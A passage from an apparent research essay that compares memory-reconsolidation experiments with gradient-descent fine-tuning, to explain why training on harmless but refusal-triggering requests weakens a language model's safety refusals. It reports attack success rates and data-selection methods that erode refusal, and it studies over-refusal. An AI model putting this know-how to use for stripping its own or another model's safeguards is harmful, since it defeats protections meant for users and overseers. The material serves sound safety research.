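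McIntosh and Chambers conclude that researchers should stop counting the 2010 study as evidence for the effect, though they do not say the same of other studies. Their conclusion seems right, because an exact replication with far more people did not find the effect, and the original result depended on exclusions that nobody can fully reconstruct.

### New sequences and new pictures

Other experiments on people do include a dormant condition, in which participants learn something new without first retrieving an old memory. The remaining participants retrieve the old memory before learning the same material. This comparison is closer to a test of whether refusal is easier to overwrite when training activates it.

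Walker and colleagues published the best-known example in 2003. Volunteers practised tapping a short sequence of keys. The next day, some of them briefly rehearsed it and then learned a different sequence, while others learned the new sequence without rehearsing the old one. On the third day, the volunteers who had rehearsed had become less accurate at the original sequence, but the others had kept their accuracy.

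The result was surprising even within reconsolidation theory. A volunteer who rehearses a sequence correctly gets no prediction error, so by Sevenster and colleagues' later account, the rehearsal should have left the memory stable. Taken at face value, the experiment by Walker and colleagues was among the best evidence that activity alone makes a memory vulnerable.

Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks tested it in seven experiments, published in 2016 as *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*. Four of them, with 64 people in all, repeated the finger-tapping procedure directly, and none found the loss of accuracy. The other three, with 48 people, asked participants to recall sequences that resembled phone numbers or passwords instead of tapping. In these, people who had retrieved the old sequence before learning the new one tended to remember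 the old one better than people who had not.

Retrieval may have protected the memory simply because recalling something correctly is a form of practice. The equivalent in fine-tuning would be to train the model on a request it already refuses, with a refusal as the target, before training it on something else. The seven experiments give no reason to think that this would leave refusal weaker.

Walker and Stickgold replied that unrecognised boundary conditions could explain the difference. Hardwicke and Shanks answered that someone would have to test those conditions first. Each experiment was small, but none found the impairment, and four followed the original procedure closely.

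Results were less clear for memories of particular events. Wichert and colleagues reported in 2013 that people remembered a set of pictures less well if they recalled them a week after first seeing them and then learned new pictures. Neither recalling the old pictures alone nor learning new ones alone impaired memory of the old set.

van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and larger sets of 60 pictures. On the ninth day the students had to pick out the original pictures from among 180. The accuracy score in the table is the percentage of original pictures they recognised, minus the percentage of other pictures they wrongly accepted.

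| What the students did a week after seeing the pictures | Accuracy on the ninth day |
|---|---|
| Recalled the old pictures and learned new ones | 64.0 |
| Learned new pictures only | 66.0 |
| Recalled the old pictures only | 73.2 |
| Neither | 76.4 |

New learning lowered accuracy by about 10 points in students who had not recalled the old pictures, and accuracy was only a further 2 points lower in students who had recalled them first. The Bayes factor favoured a further drop by about two to one, which is too weak to settle whether recall has an effect. But van Schie and colleagues failed to replicate the finding that new learning is harmless without recall, which the original argument depended on.

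The design should, if anything, have favoured the theory. Students who recalled the old pictures did so in the room where they had first seen them, while those who only learned new pictures did so in a different room. The setting should therefore have made the memory of the old pictures more active in the first group than in the second.

### Explanations for the failures

Defenders of the theory have given several reasons why a reminder might not work, as they did for the drug experiments. One is that the replications changed the procedure. Some used pictures of spiders or faces, played bursts of loud noise to measure blinking, or asked people to rate how much they expected a shock, any of which might change how people learn. Chalkia and colleagues tested this explanation most directly by going back to coloured squares and using neither noise nor ratings, and they still did not find the effect.

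Weak original learning is a more serious worry because it affected some of the drug experiments, but it doesn't explain the failure by Chalkia and colleagues. Both of their groups responded clearly more to the square paired with shocks by the end of training, and that difference had disappeared by the end of extinction. Golkar and colleagues also got the same result after excluding people who had learned poorly.

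A third reply, also made about the drug experiments, is that the reminder did not surprise people enough. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Moderate Partially Reduplicated Conditioned Stimuli as Retrieval Cue Can Increase Effect* by varying how much of the original picture the reminder contained. Eighty people learned that a picture of three solid figures was often followed by a shock. The next day, groups of 20 saw none, one, two or all three of the figures, then went through extinction 10 minutes later. Li and colleagues expected that two figures might work best, because people would still expect a shock and the change would hold their attention.

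Fear returned in people who had seen one figure or none. Seeing two or three figures stopped fear from returning after new shocks, but only two figures also stopped it from returning overnight. This supports the idea that reminders differ in their effects, but it fits poorly with the 2010 experiment, in which Schiller and colleagues used the complete original picture as the reminder and reported that it prevented overnight recovery. The groups also had only 20 people each, so the pattern needs to be replicated before it can explain other laboratories' failures.

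The same reply also has trouble explaining the original experiment by Schiller and colleagues. The square had appeared without a shock on 10 of its 16 showings in training, so one more showing without a shock can hardly have surprised anyone. If a reminder needs a prediction error to work, this experiment should have failed too.

Rat studies have dealt better with the circularity that weakens this defence in human studies. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* describes a way to choose the reminder in advance. The experimenters first used midazolam, a sedative that can disrupt a destabilised memory, to find out which reminders destabilised rats' fear of a place. They then followed reminders with extinction instead of the drug. Extinction prevented the fear from returning only when it followed the kind of reminder that had made the memory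 vulnerable to midazolam. Because a separate experiment had identified the destabilising reminders, the extinction result could have counted against the theory.

Timing and the age of the memory may matter too. The best evidence on timing comes from Monfils and colleagues, whose rats showed the effect when extinction followed the reminder by 10 minutes or one hour, but not by six hours. Chalkia and colleagues used the 10-minute gap, so a badly chosen gap cannot explain their result. *The computational nature of memory modification* discusses a failure in mice that had learned their fear 29 days before the reminder, compared with one day for the rats. It proposes that animals attribute each experience to a hidden cause, and that they revise an old memory when a new experience seems to have the same cause and form a new memory when it does not. After a month, an animal has more reason to suppose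 that the cause has changed. This could reconcile the mouse and rat results, but the explanation was made to fit known failures and still needs to predict new ones.

### How much of the claim survives

Some laboratories do find that a reminder helps. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* reports a benefit in people trained with unpleasant sounds rather than shocks. In *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace*, the benefit remained 18 months later, when the experimenters paired the old cue with shocks again, but only 19 people contributed data to that follow-up. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* adds a more recent positive result. But *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* concludes that only a minority of later studies have repeated the original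 finding.

Kredlow, Unger and Otto combined the experiments available by 2016. In people, they found a small to moderate advantage for extinction after a reminder. In animals, they found a large effect on memories of rewards but no significant advantage for fear memories, even though the method began with rats. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished, but a statistical correction for missing studies did not change the estimates. The human estimate predates the replication by Chalkia and colleagues and the correction to the 2010 study.

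Independent laboratories have had both successes and failures in repeating the original result on fear in animals, and the midazolam experiments give a plausible reason for some of the failures. A reminder may therefore change the effect of extinction under particular conditions. In people, the largest direct test found no such change.

Neither result shows that a dormant memory is safer from new learning than an active one, because ordinary extinction also activates the fear. The sequence and picture experiments did compare dormant and active memories. In the sequence experiments, retrieval did not make people forget more and may have helped them remember. In the picture experiment, new learning damaged the old memory almost as much without retrieval as with it.

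## What gradient theory predicts

The memory experiments left it unclear whether an active memory is easier to overwrite than a dormant one, partly because nobody can watch a memory change inside a volunteer. Training changes a language model through a calculation with known rules, so the effect of a single step is fairly clear. It depends on activation multiplied by mismatch, so refusal changes little if either is close to zero. The effect of hundreds of steps is less clear.

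### One training step and an unseen request

Suppose a model trains on an input $x$ with target $y$. What matters for safety is the effect on some other input $x'$, such as a harmful request that is not in the training data, and on the answer $y'$ that the model ought to give it, here a refusal. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

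As long as the step is small, the log-probability of the refusal then changes by

$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\nabla \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The dot between the gradients is an inner product, the sum of their products at each weight. Learning the training example makes the refusal more likely if this sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the negative case interference.

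The formula is approximate because the gradients change as the weights move. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that, for a small GPT-2 model, the formula generally predicted the change in loss from one step to within 10 per cent.

### Activation multiplied by error

Take one layer of the network, in which a weight matrix $W$ turns incoming activations $h$ into outputs $s = Wh$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, which lists how fast $\log p(y \mid x)$ would rise as each output grew. The weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ has the gradient $\delta_i h_j$, so the inner product for this layer splits in two:

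$$\sum_{i,j} (\delta'_i h'_j)(\delta_i h_j) = (h' \cdot h)\,(\delta' \cdot \delta).$$

The first factor, $h' \cdot h$, is large when the two inputs activate the same features. The second, $\delta' \cdot \delta$, is positive when the two targets push the layer's outputs in the same direction and negative when they push them in opposite directions.

A harmless request that the model refuses shares active features with a harmful one, so $h' \cdot h$ is large. If the training target is a helpful answer, the error signals for the two requests point in opposite directions and the gradient step weakens refusal. The step strengthens refusal when the target is a refusal, because the signals then point in the same direction. But if the model was already certain to give that refusal, $\delta$ is nearly zero and the step barely changes the weights, however active the refusal features are.

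*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes the gradient of a whole network in the same way, as a list of activations, each multiplied by its potential effect on the output. A language model has many layers and reads many tokens, so the total effect is a sum of such products over layers and pairs of tokens, and products with opposite signs can cancel. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that when one model was trained on several subjects by reinforcement learning, the whole-model gradients were nearly at right angles, even though the gradients consistently conflicted within individual modules. A small inner product for the whole model therefore doesn't guarantee that training leaves refusal unchanged.

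The factoring also holds for a LoRA adapter. At the first step $B$ is zero, so only $B$ receives a gradient, and $h' \cdot h$ becomes $Ah' \cdot Ah$, the dot product of the same activations after $A$ has reduced each to a few numbers.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in all the model's log-probabilities as a product of three terms:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x', x)\,G(x, y).$$

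$G$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, so it is an exact measure of mismatch. $K$ measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs, and for the final layer alone it reduces to $h' \cdot h$. $A$ depends only on the model's current predictions for $x'$, and it makes a log-probability hard to change when the model is already almost certain.

In their example with handwritten digits, training a network to label a picture as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the digits look alike. It has little effect on digits that look different. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the framework to models that refuse too much, but analyses only the first token of the response.

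The first token illustrates what $G$ does. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the opening word of a refusal and 0.01 to the opening word of the target answer. The training step pushes the refusal word down with a strength of 0.98. If the model had instead spread its probability evenly over a hundred opening words, the target would still have a probability of 0.01, but the push against the refusal word would be only 0.01. An unlikely target therefore damages refusal mainly when the model had assigned refusal a high probability.

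Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar idea on general abilities. They nearly eliminated forgetting by ignoring, during training, the tokens where the target contradicted a confident prediction by the model. They then developed a gentler method that gives each token less weight the more confident the model is. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5, while their method lowered it only to 80.1, with almost the same gain in mathematics. Training against confident predictions therefore seems to cause much of this forgetting, though they did not measure refusal.

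### A worked example

The smallest model that can show all this has one refusal feature $f$, which is 1 when active and 0 when dormant. It refuses with probability

$$p = \sigma(wf + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w = 4$ and $b = -2$. A harmful test request has $f = 1$, so the model refuses it with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. For a training input, the error $e$ is the predicted probability of refusing minus the target, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers $w$ by $0.5\,e f$ and $b$ by $0.5\,e$.

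In the overridden condition, adding −6 during training pushes the output towards complying. The feature stays fully active, and the addition is removed before the test.

| Condition | Chance of refusing the training input | Error | Refusal of the harmful request after one step | Steps until it falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged and contradicted | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.754 | 3 |
| Engaged and confirmed | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.893 | Never |
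| Dormant, target complies | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.874 | About 98 |
| Engaged but overridden | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.879 | About 350 |

The feature is equally active in three of these rows, yet the results range from clear damage to a slight strengthening. The confirmed and overridden conditions do less harm than the dormant one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if activity alone made refusal fragile.

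The dormant step still lowers the quantity inside $\sigma$ a little, because $b$ contributes to every prediction and changes whether or not the feature is on. The contradicted step lowers it about 15 times as much. The larger error accounts for a factor of 7.4, and the active feature accounts for a factor of 2 because it lets $w$ change as well as $b$. The active feature also causes the larger error by making the model predict refusal.

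The first-order formula predicts the right direction of change but underestimates the drop. It predicts 0.793 after the contradicted step, and the true value is 0.754. When a refusal is nearly certain, its probability falls slowly at first and then faster as the refusal becomes less certain, so a model can move some distance towards complying before it visibly refuses less often.

### Dormant features and the weights upstream

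If a feature is zero, the weights that multiply it have zero gradient. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a geometric version of this, in which a layer's update lies in the span of its inputs and the errors only set the update's size.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, used this fact to protect old knowledge. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on eight successive tasks, each teaching it to label new kinds of relation between people, places and organisations. After each task, they recorded which directions the inputs had used in every layer and limited later changes along those directions. Final accuracy rose from 35.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 71.6 per cent, and a version that used only the geometry of past inputs reached 67.1 per cent. When they rotated the recorded directions but kept the strength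 of the protection the same, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. The method therefore depended on limiting changes along the right directions, and taking smaller steps could not replace this.

The upstream weights that compute the feature can still receive a gradient when the feature is zero. Their gradient depends on the activations they read and the error passed back through the feature, and neither has to be zero.

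To see this in the small model, let the feature be the difference of two earlier activations, $f = u_1 a_1 + u_2 a_2$ with $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$. The harmful request has $a = (1, 0)$, so $f = 1$ as before. A training input with $a = (1, 1)$ leaves the feature dormant because the two activations cancel. One step towards complying on this input now also lowers $u_1$, which the harmful request relies on, and refusal of the harmful request drops from 0.881 to 0.728. This drop is larger than the one the contradicted step caused when only $w$ and $b$ could change. If the upstream weights can change in the contradicted condition too, refusal falls to 0.006, so the order of the conditions stays the same.

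Some networks have units that can switch off completely, which blocks the backpropagated error. The refusal direction is a pattern across many activations and cannot switch off this way, so a value of zero along it is little evidence that the weights producing it are protected from being overwritten.

### Why similar tasks interfere most

If overlap and error multiply, the most damaging new task should be moderately similar to the old one, because a very different task shares few features with it and an identical task produces no error. As a crude sketch, suppose overlap is proportional to similarity $V$, which runs from 0 to 1, and error is proportional to $1 - V$. Their product is then proportional to $V(1-V)$, which is largest at $V = 1/2$.

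Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, found this pattern in networks small enough to analyse exactly. They trained a "student" network with two hidden units to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, each with a single hidden unit. They controlled how similar the two tasks were through the similarity of the teachers' weights. The student forgot the first task most when the tasks were moderately similar.

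Lee and colleagues explain this by whether the student re-uses a unit or activates a new one. After the first task, one student unit has specialised and the other is nearly idle. If the second teacher is unrelated to the first, the student learns the new task with the idle unit and leaves the specialised one almost unchanged. If the second teacher is identical, the specialised unit needs no lasting change. If it is related but not identical, the specialised unit is a useful starting point, so gradient descent adjusts it and performance on the first task falls. They saw the same pattern in a network that classified blended pictures of clothing.

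Mathematics is like the unrelated teacher, and a harmless request that sounds harmful is like the related one, because it uses many of the features that support refusal but needs a different answer. The analogy is loose because both of the student's tasks drew their inputs from the same distribution. The experiment varied what the network had to do with its inputs and did not compare dormant inputs with active ones.

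Kim and Choi saw something similar in a language model, where their geometric protection failed on near-duplicate labels. After the model learned "state or province of birth" with only that protection, it got all 41 test sentences for "state or provinces of residence" wrong. Both labels relied on the same directions, so protecting those directions could not keep the labels separate.

A common way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. Lee and colleagues found that this worked very well when the old and new tasks were nearly identical or unrelated, but poorly when they were partly similar. In those cases, a penalty on changing important weights sometimes protected the first task better. Mixing in refusal examples may therefore help least when the new data tends to trigger refusals, though the networks they studied are too simple to establish this.

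### Updates that start out harmless

The inner product describes one step from one starting point. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that updates which avoid refusal at first can turn towards it later. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, then after a short training time $t$

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

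The first term describes a straight path. The second describes how the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move. This second term can have a component along the directions that refusal depends on even if $g$ has none.

Springer and colleagues measure damage to a safety behaviour as $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the model's parameters and the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to parameter changes in each direction. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quadratic form for changes in behaviour generally. The form implies that two updates of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on their direction.

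If the initial direction of training already points into the sensitive directions, the weights move along them in proportion to $t$ and the damage grows as $t^2$. If the path enters them only by curving, the movement grows as $t^2$ and the damage as $t^4$. Doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second. On this account, refusal-prone data do more harm early in training, as in the worked example, but dormant data do harm later, so a long run on them may still be unsafe.

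Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but that holds only where the bend in the training path points into the sensitive directions. They did not measure the bend, because doing so in a large model takes too much computation. Instead, they measured how far the finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning of two small models, the overlap mostly separated harmful data sets from harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not. An update can also overlap because it pointed that way from the start, so the result does not show that the path bent.

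There is some direct evidence that a different kind of curvature matters, that of the loss. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned a very small model, Pythia-70M, and then trained it again on ordinary text. The second-order term in the fine-tuned behaviour's loss became more important with more concentrated fine-tuning data. This term measures how sharply that loss curves along the update, so it can cause forgetting even when the path doesn't bend and the gradients don't conflict.

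In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the conflict from the training data. They ranked the everyday instructions in Alpaca by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradient of openly harmful training, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate rose from 6.2 per cent to 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7 per cent. They conclude that gradient conflict affects how bad the damage is but is not necessary for it.

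The result is a serious problem for any theory that relies on conflict alone, but the training was unusually harsh. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Training a LoRA adapter on 100 such examples left the score at 68.2 and the attack success rate at 2.4 per cent. Much of the damage may therefore have come from large, indiscriminate changes to the weights. The ranking also used whole gradients, which can hide conflict within individual modules.

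Guo and colleagues also report that after fine-tuning, the curvature for refusal rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They estimated curvature from squared gradients with refusals as targets, which shrink as the model's error shrinks. The estimate will be low for a model that almost always refuses and will rise once the model starts to comply. The rise may therefore be a result of the model losing refusal rather than the cause of that loss, although this does not explain why it was confined to the last layers.

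### What the optimiser changes

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates based on plain gradient products correlated at only about 0.11 with the true contributions of training examples under Adam, though it also reports 0.74 for another comparison.

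Adam's first step moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by the full learning rate, whatever the size of the error. In the worked example, refusal would therefore fall to 0.731 in both the overridden and contradicted conditions. It would be 0.818 in the dormant condition, because $w$ still has no gradient there.

A real model is less extreme, because each weight also receives gradients from everything else in the training data, such as the wording of the answers, and a small refusal error has little effect by comparison. So under Adam, a temporary addition should protect refusal only if it makes the refusal error small compared with the other errors that reach the same weights. Measuring gradients in models with refusal suppressed can test this. The direction of the errors also matters more, because if every example pushes against refusal, the pushes add up over a run, while corrections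 of wording partly cancel.

Adam also weakens protections that only filter the gradient. When Kim and Choi restricted the gradient but not Adam's rescaling of the step, retention of earlier tasks fell from 82.1 to 60.3 per cent, because the rescaling turned the update back towards the protected directions.

### The comparison with reconsolidation

Gradient descent and reconsolidation have the same main condition for weakening a response. A training step weakens an active refusal only when the target contradicts it, just as propranolol weakened an active fear only when there was also a prediction error.

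But the error has a different role in each theory. In reconsolidation theory, it makes the memory changeable, and the effect on the memory depends on what follows, which may be a drug or new learning. In gradient descent, the error directly changes the model's weights, without first making them easier to change, and the target determines the direction of the change. The Amsterdam researchers also proposed a limbo in which too many surprises leave the memory stable. Gradient descent has no such state, so more contradicting examples weaken refusal further.

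Gradient theory and reconsolidation theory disagree most clearly about a reminder given before unrelated training. Suppose a researcher shows a model a hundred harmful requests, lets it refuse them all, and then fine-tunes it on mathematics. Gradient theory predicts that the reminder will make no difference, because running a model on an input doesn't change its weights, and the activations don't carry over to the next input. If the mathematics training uses the same examples in the same order with the same random numbers, the final weights should be the same with or without the reminder. Reconsolidation theory, taken literally, would allow the reminder to make refusal easier to overwrite.

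A reminder can matter if it is part of the training. A safety instruction in the same prompt as a mathematics problem is part of the training input and is active while the model computes the error. A reminder can also be a training step of its own, with a refusal as the target. That step changes the weights directly and affects later steps through Adam's running averages. The average of the gradients keeps pushing the weights towards refusal for a few steps. The average of the squared gradients can make the affected weights move less for hundreds of steps at common settings. Both effects would tend to protect refusal, whereas reconsolidation theory predicts that the reminder would make it easier to overwrite.

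No published experiment appears to have tested a reminder before unrelated training in a language model, but *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) applies memory reconsolidation to the long-term memory of AI agents. *ZenBrain* (2026) measures the prediction error between a stored fact and incoming information. It confirms the fact if the error is below 0.1, edits or merges it at intermediate values, and creates a new record from 0.7 upwards. This closely copies the biological theory, including its claim that a large surprise creates a separate memory. However, the designers wrote these rules for a store of facts, so the rules are not evidence about how training changes a model's weights.

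## Training on harmless requests that the model refuses

Gradient theory predicts that training weakens refusal most when a request triggers it but the target response complies. Wang and colleagues tested this most directly in the opening experiment, where harmless requests reworded to make refusal likely did far more damage than the same requests in their original wording. This doesn't show that refusal during training caused the damage, because rewording a request can change more than the likelihood of refusal.

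### Varying how often the model refuses

To investigate the cause more closely, Wang and colleagues took 100 everyday requests and wrote four versions of each, all with the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more likely to refuse each successive version. They trained a separate copy of the model on each version's 100 requests for 250 steps. A judge model then scored the copies' replies to the 520 harmful test requests on the same 1-to-5 harmfulness scale as before.

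| Version of the training requests | Refused before training | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth | 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before fine-tuning, and a copy trained on the original wording scored 1.00. All the copies were trained to give the same answers, so the answers cannot explain the rise.

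Each score comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Another seed might have given somewhat different scores, so the uneven gaps between the scores in the table may mean little. The order of the scores is harder to dismiss, because if the versions made no difference, four scores would fall in this order only once in 24 times.

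The series doesn't show whether refusal weakens because its representation is active during training or because the helpful answer differs from the model's own response. A version that the model refuses more often probably activates the representation more strongly, and it also creates a larger mismatch between that response and the helpful answer, so the results fit both explanations equally well.

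### Shortcuts

A second experiment on the same model shows that provoking refusal during training is not enough to cause damage. Wang and colleagues added refusal-provoking wording to ordinary requests in three amounts and three arrangements. For a given amount, the added wording was the same in every arrangement. In two arrangements it followed a regular pattern, so the model could learn to disregard anything that fitted the pattern and keep refusing elsewhere. The third arrangement had no such pattern.

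In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of training requests that the model refused before training, and the second is the attack success rate on the 520 harmful requests after training.

| Arrangement | Small amount | Medium amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 100%, then 13% | 81%, then 9% | 100%, then 17% |
| Pattern B | 72%, then 9% | 64%, then 6% | 94%, then 5% |
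| No pattern | 33%, then 11% | 43%, then 32% | 91%, then 69% |

With the large amount, the model at first refused 94 per cent of the requests with pattern B and 91 per cent of those without a pattern. It complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests after training on those with pattern B, and with 69 per cent after training on those without a pattern. Across all nine cells, the rank correlation between initial refusal and later compliance was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that the cells ranked in the same order on both measures. Compliance rose with initial refusal only in the row without a pattern.

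Wang and colleagues conclude that damage requires both a large mismatch and no available shortcut. This is consistent with the activation-times-error account, because when the training requests share a regular pattern that harmful requests lack, the model can correct its errors by changing the weights attached to that pattern. But nobody could have predicted the result from the initial refusal rates alone.

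The model may need time to find the shortcut. Wang and colleagues tracked the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through training. Pattern B made it comply with harmful requests early on, but most of that damage had disappeared by step 300. The model trained without a pattern also partly recovered, though it remained the worst. Perhaps the model first refuses less in general and only later learns the narrower rule. If so, a developer who tests a model halfway through training could get a misleading result.

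The shortcut condition is also hard to test, because there is no way yet to tell in advance whether a data set offers a shortcut. The boundary conditions of reconsolidation have a similar weakness. One candidate measure was how easily a simple linear test separates the altered requests from the originals, but the test separated them in every arrangement, including the damaging one. If another refusal-prone data set did no harm, defenders of the condition could always say afterwards that the model must have found a shortcut. The grid avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues built the patterns into the data before training.

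### Controls and single runs

The damage occurred in three models. After training on 1,000 refusal-prone examples, average harmfulness on the same 520 requests reached 2.56 for Llama-3.2-3B, 2.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.08 for Qwen3-4B. Training on the original wording gave scores between 1.00 and 1.13, and training on an openly harmful data set gave scores between 4.59 and 4.74. The conditions ranked in the same order on two other sets of harmful requests. This consistency partly offsets the uncertainty from running each condition only once.

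Rewording the requests does some damage even when it isn't meant to provoke refusal. On the smallest Llama model, plain paraphrases raised the attack success rate from 4 to 16 per cent, and versions in an overly cautious style raised it to 23 per cent, both far below 94 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not establish whether the cautious versions did less damage because they provoked less refusal or because what the model learned from them transferred less.

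They also varied the share of refusal-prone requests in a set of 1,000, filling the rest with ordinary requests from the same collection. The attack success rate was 11 per cent when 10 per cent of the requests were refusal-prone, and 15 per cent when the share was 30 or 50 per cent. It rose to 30 per cent at a share of 70 per cent, 72 per cent at a share of 90 per cent, and 94 per cent when every request was refusal-prone. A few wrongly refused requests in a large ordinary data set therefore seem to do little harm.

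Other filler protected the model much less. Mixing all 1,000 refusal-prone examples with 1,000 mathematics problems still gave an attack success rate of 81 per cent, and mixing them with 1,000 dialogue summaries gave 86 per cent. The difference may arise because these sets contained twice as many refusal-prone examples as the earlier half-and-half set, although the proportion was the same. Ordinary requests may also protect better than mathematics because they exercise the same habit of answering general questions, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

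These mixtures also show roughly how much single runs vary. With 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 added mathematics problems, the attack success rates were 86, 81, 95 and 56 per cent. It is hard to see why extra mathematics would first raise compliance and then cut it, so much of this variation is probably due to chance. The gap between 5 and 69 per cent in the grid is larger than any of these swings, but a gap of 10 points in one of these experiments is very weak evidence of a real difference.

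Wang and colleagues also checked whether refusal-prone requests change a model's weights in the same way as openly harmful training. After 25 steps of training on 100 examples, they compared the changes in one type of weight matrix by cosine similarity. The changes from refusal-prone requests had a similarity of 0.14 to those from one harmful data set and 0.30 to those from another. For the same requests in their original wording, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.11 and 0.29. The changes from the two harmful data sets had a similarity of only 0.26 to each other, so by this measure the second was closer to the requests in their original wording than to the first.

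The difference was clearer when they kept only the 5 per cent of weights where the refusal-prone and original wordings had produced the most different changes. On those weights, the refusal-prone requests had similarities of 0.13 and 0.23 to the harmful data sets, against 0.04 and 0.20 for the original wording. The similarity between the two wordings fell from 0.62 to −0.06, partly because the weights were selected for the difference between them. All this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, and the behavioural results are much stronger.

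### Training that aims to reduce wrongful refusals

Developers often want to reduce over-refusal, which is a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. An obvious way is to train the model on such requests paired with helpful answers. Researchers who do this generally report that the model remains safe, even though the method appears to be the same one that Wang and colleagues found so damaging.

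Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, collected about 16,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, keeping only those that at least one of four models refused. Each answer distinguishes the safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail and explains what would be risky about the unsafe one. The researchers mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones and trained several models on the result.

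For Llama-3 8B, the share of harmless test requests that the model answered at least in part rose from 57.4 to 98.8 per cent on the researchers' own test and from 44.6 to 64.7 per cent on an independent one. The share of harmful requests that it handled safely stayed at 100 per cent on one test and rose slightly on three others. The scoring favours partial answers, because a reply that gives safe information and withholds the rest counts as a success on both harmless and harmful requests. But the models also resisted deliberate attacks on their refusals at least as well after training as before. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one attack fell from 51.5 to 45.5 per cent.

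They started from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the helpful answers had no established refusals to contradict. In one comparison, Llama-3 8B trained only on worked examples of reasoning handled 17.1 per cent of harmful requests safely. When they added 1,300 harmless requests, with reasoning about the safe and unsafe readings, the figure rose to 100 per cent. The added answers avoided outright refusals, so the model seems to have learned caution from the reasoning.

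Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, offer a closer comparison because they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as in the grid. They combined 3,000 wrongly refused requests, paired with helpful answers, with a separate safety data set. Training on the safety set alone raised refusals of harmful requests on a standard list from 94 to 100 per cent, but also raised refusals of their harmless test requests from 65 to 93 per cent. With the answered requests added, the model refused 96 per cent of the harmful requests and only 32 per cent of the harmless ones. It also refused 74 per cent of harmful requests disguised to get past refusal, compared with 81 per cent after training on the safety set alone and 53 per cent before fine-tuning.

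Wu and colleagues also tried preference training, which explicitly trains the model to favour a helpful answer over a refusal to the same request. The trained model refused 89 per cent of the standard harmful list, slightly less than the starting model, but it refused 66 per cent of the disguised requests, which was still more than the starting model.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, more cleanly isolated the downside of adding answered harmless requests. They took two models that already refused harmful requests and trained copies of each on more harmful requests with safe replies. They trained other copies on the same harmful requests in the same order, alternating with harmless requests that looked like attempts to get past refusal. The harmless requests were paired with answers the model itself had given.

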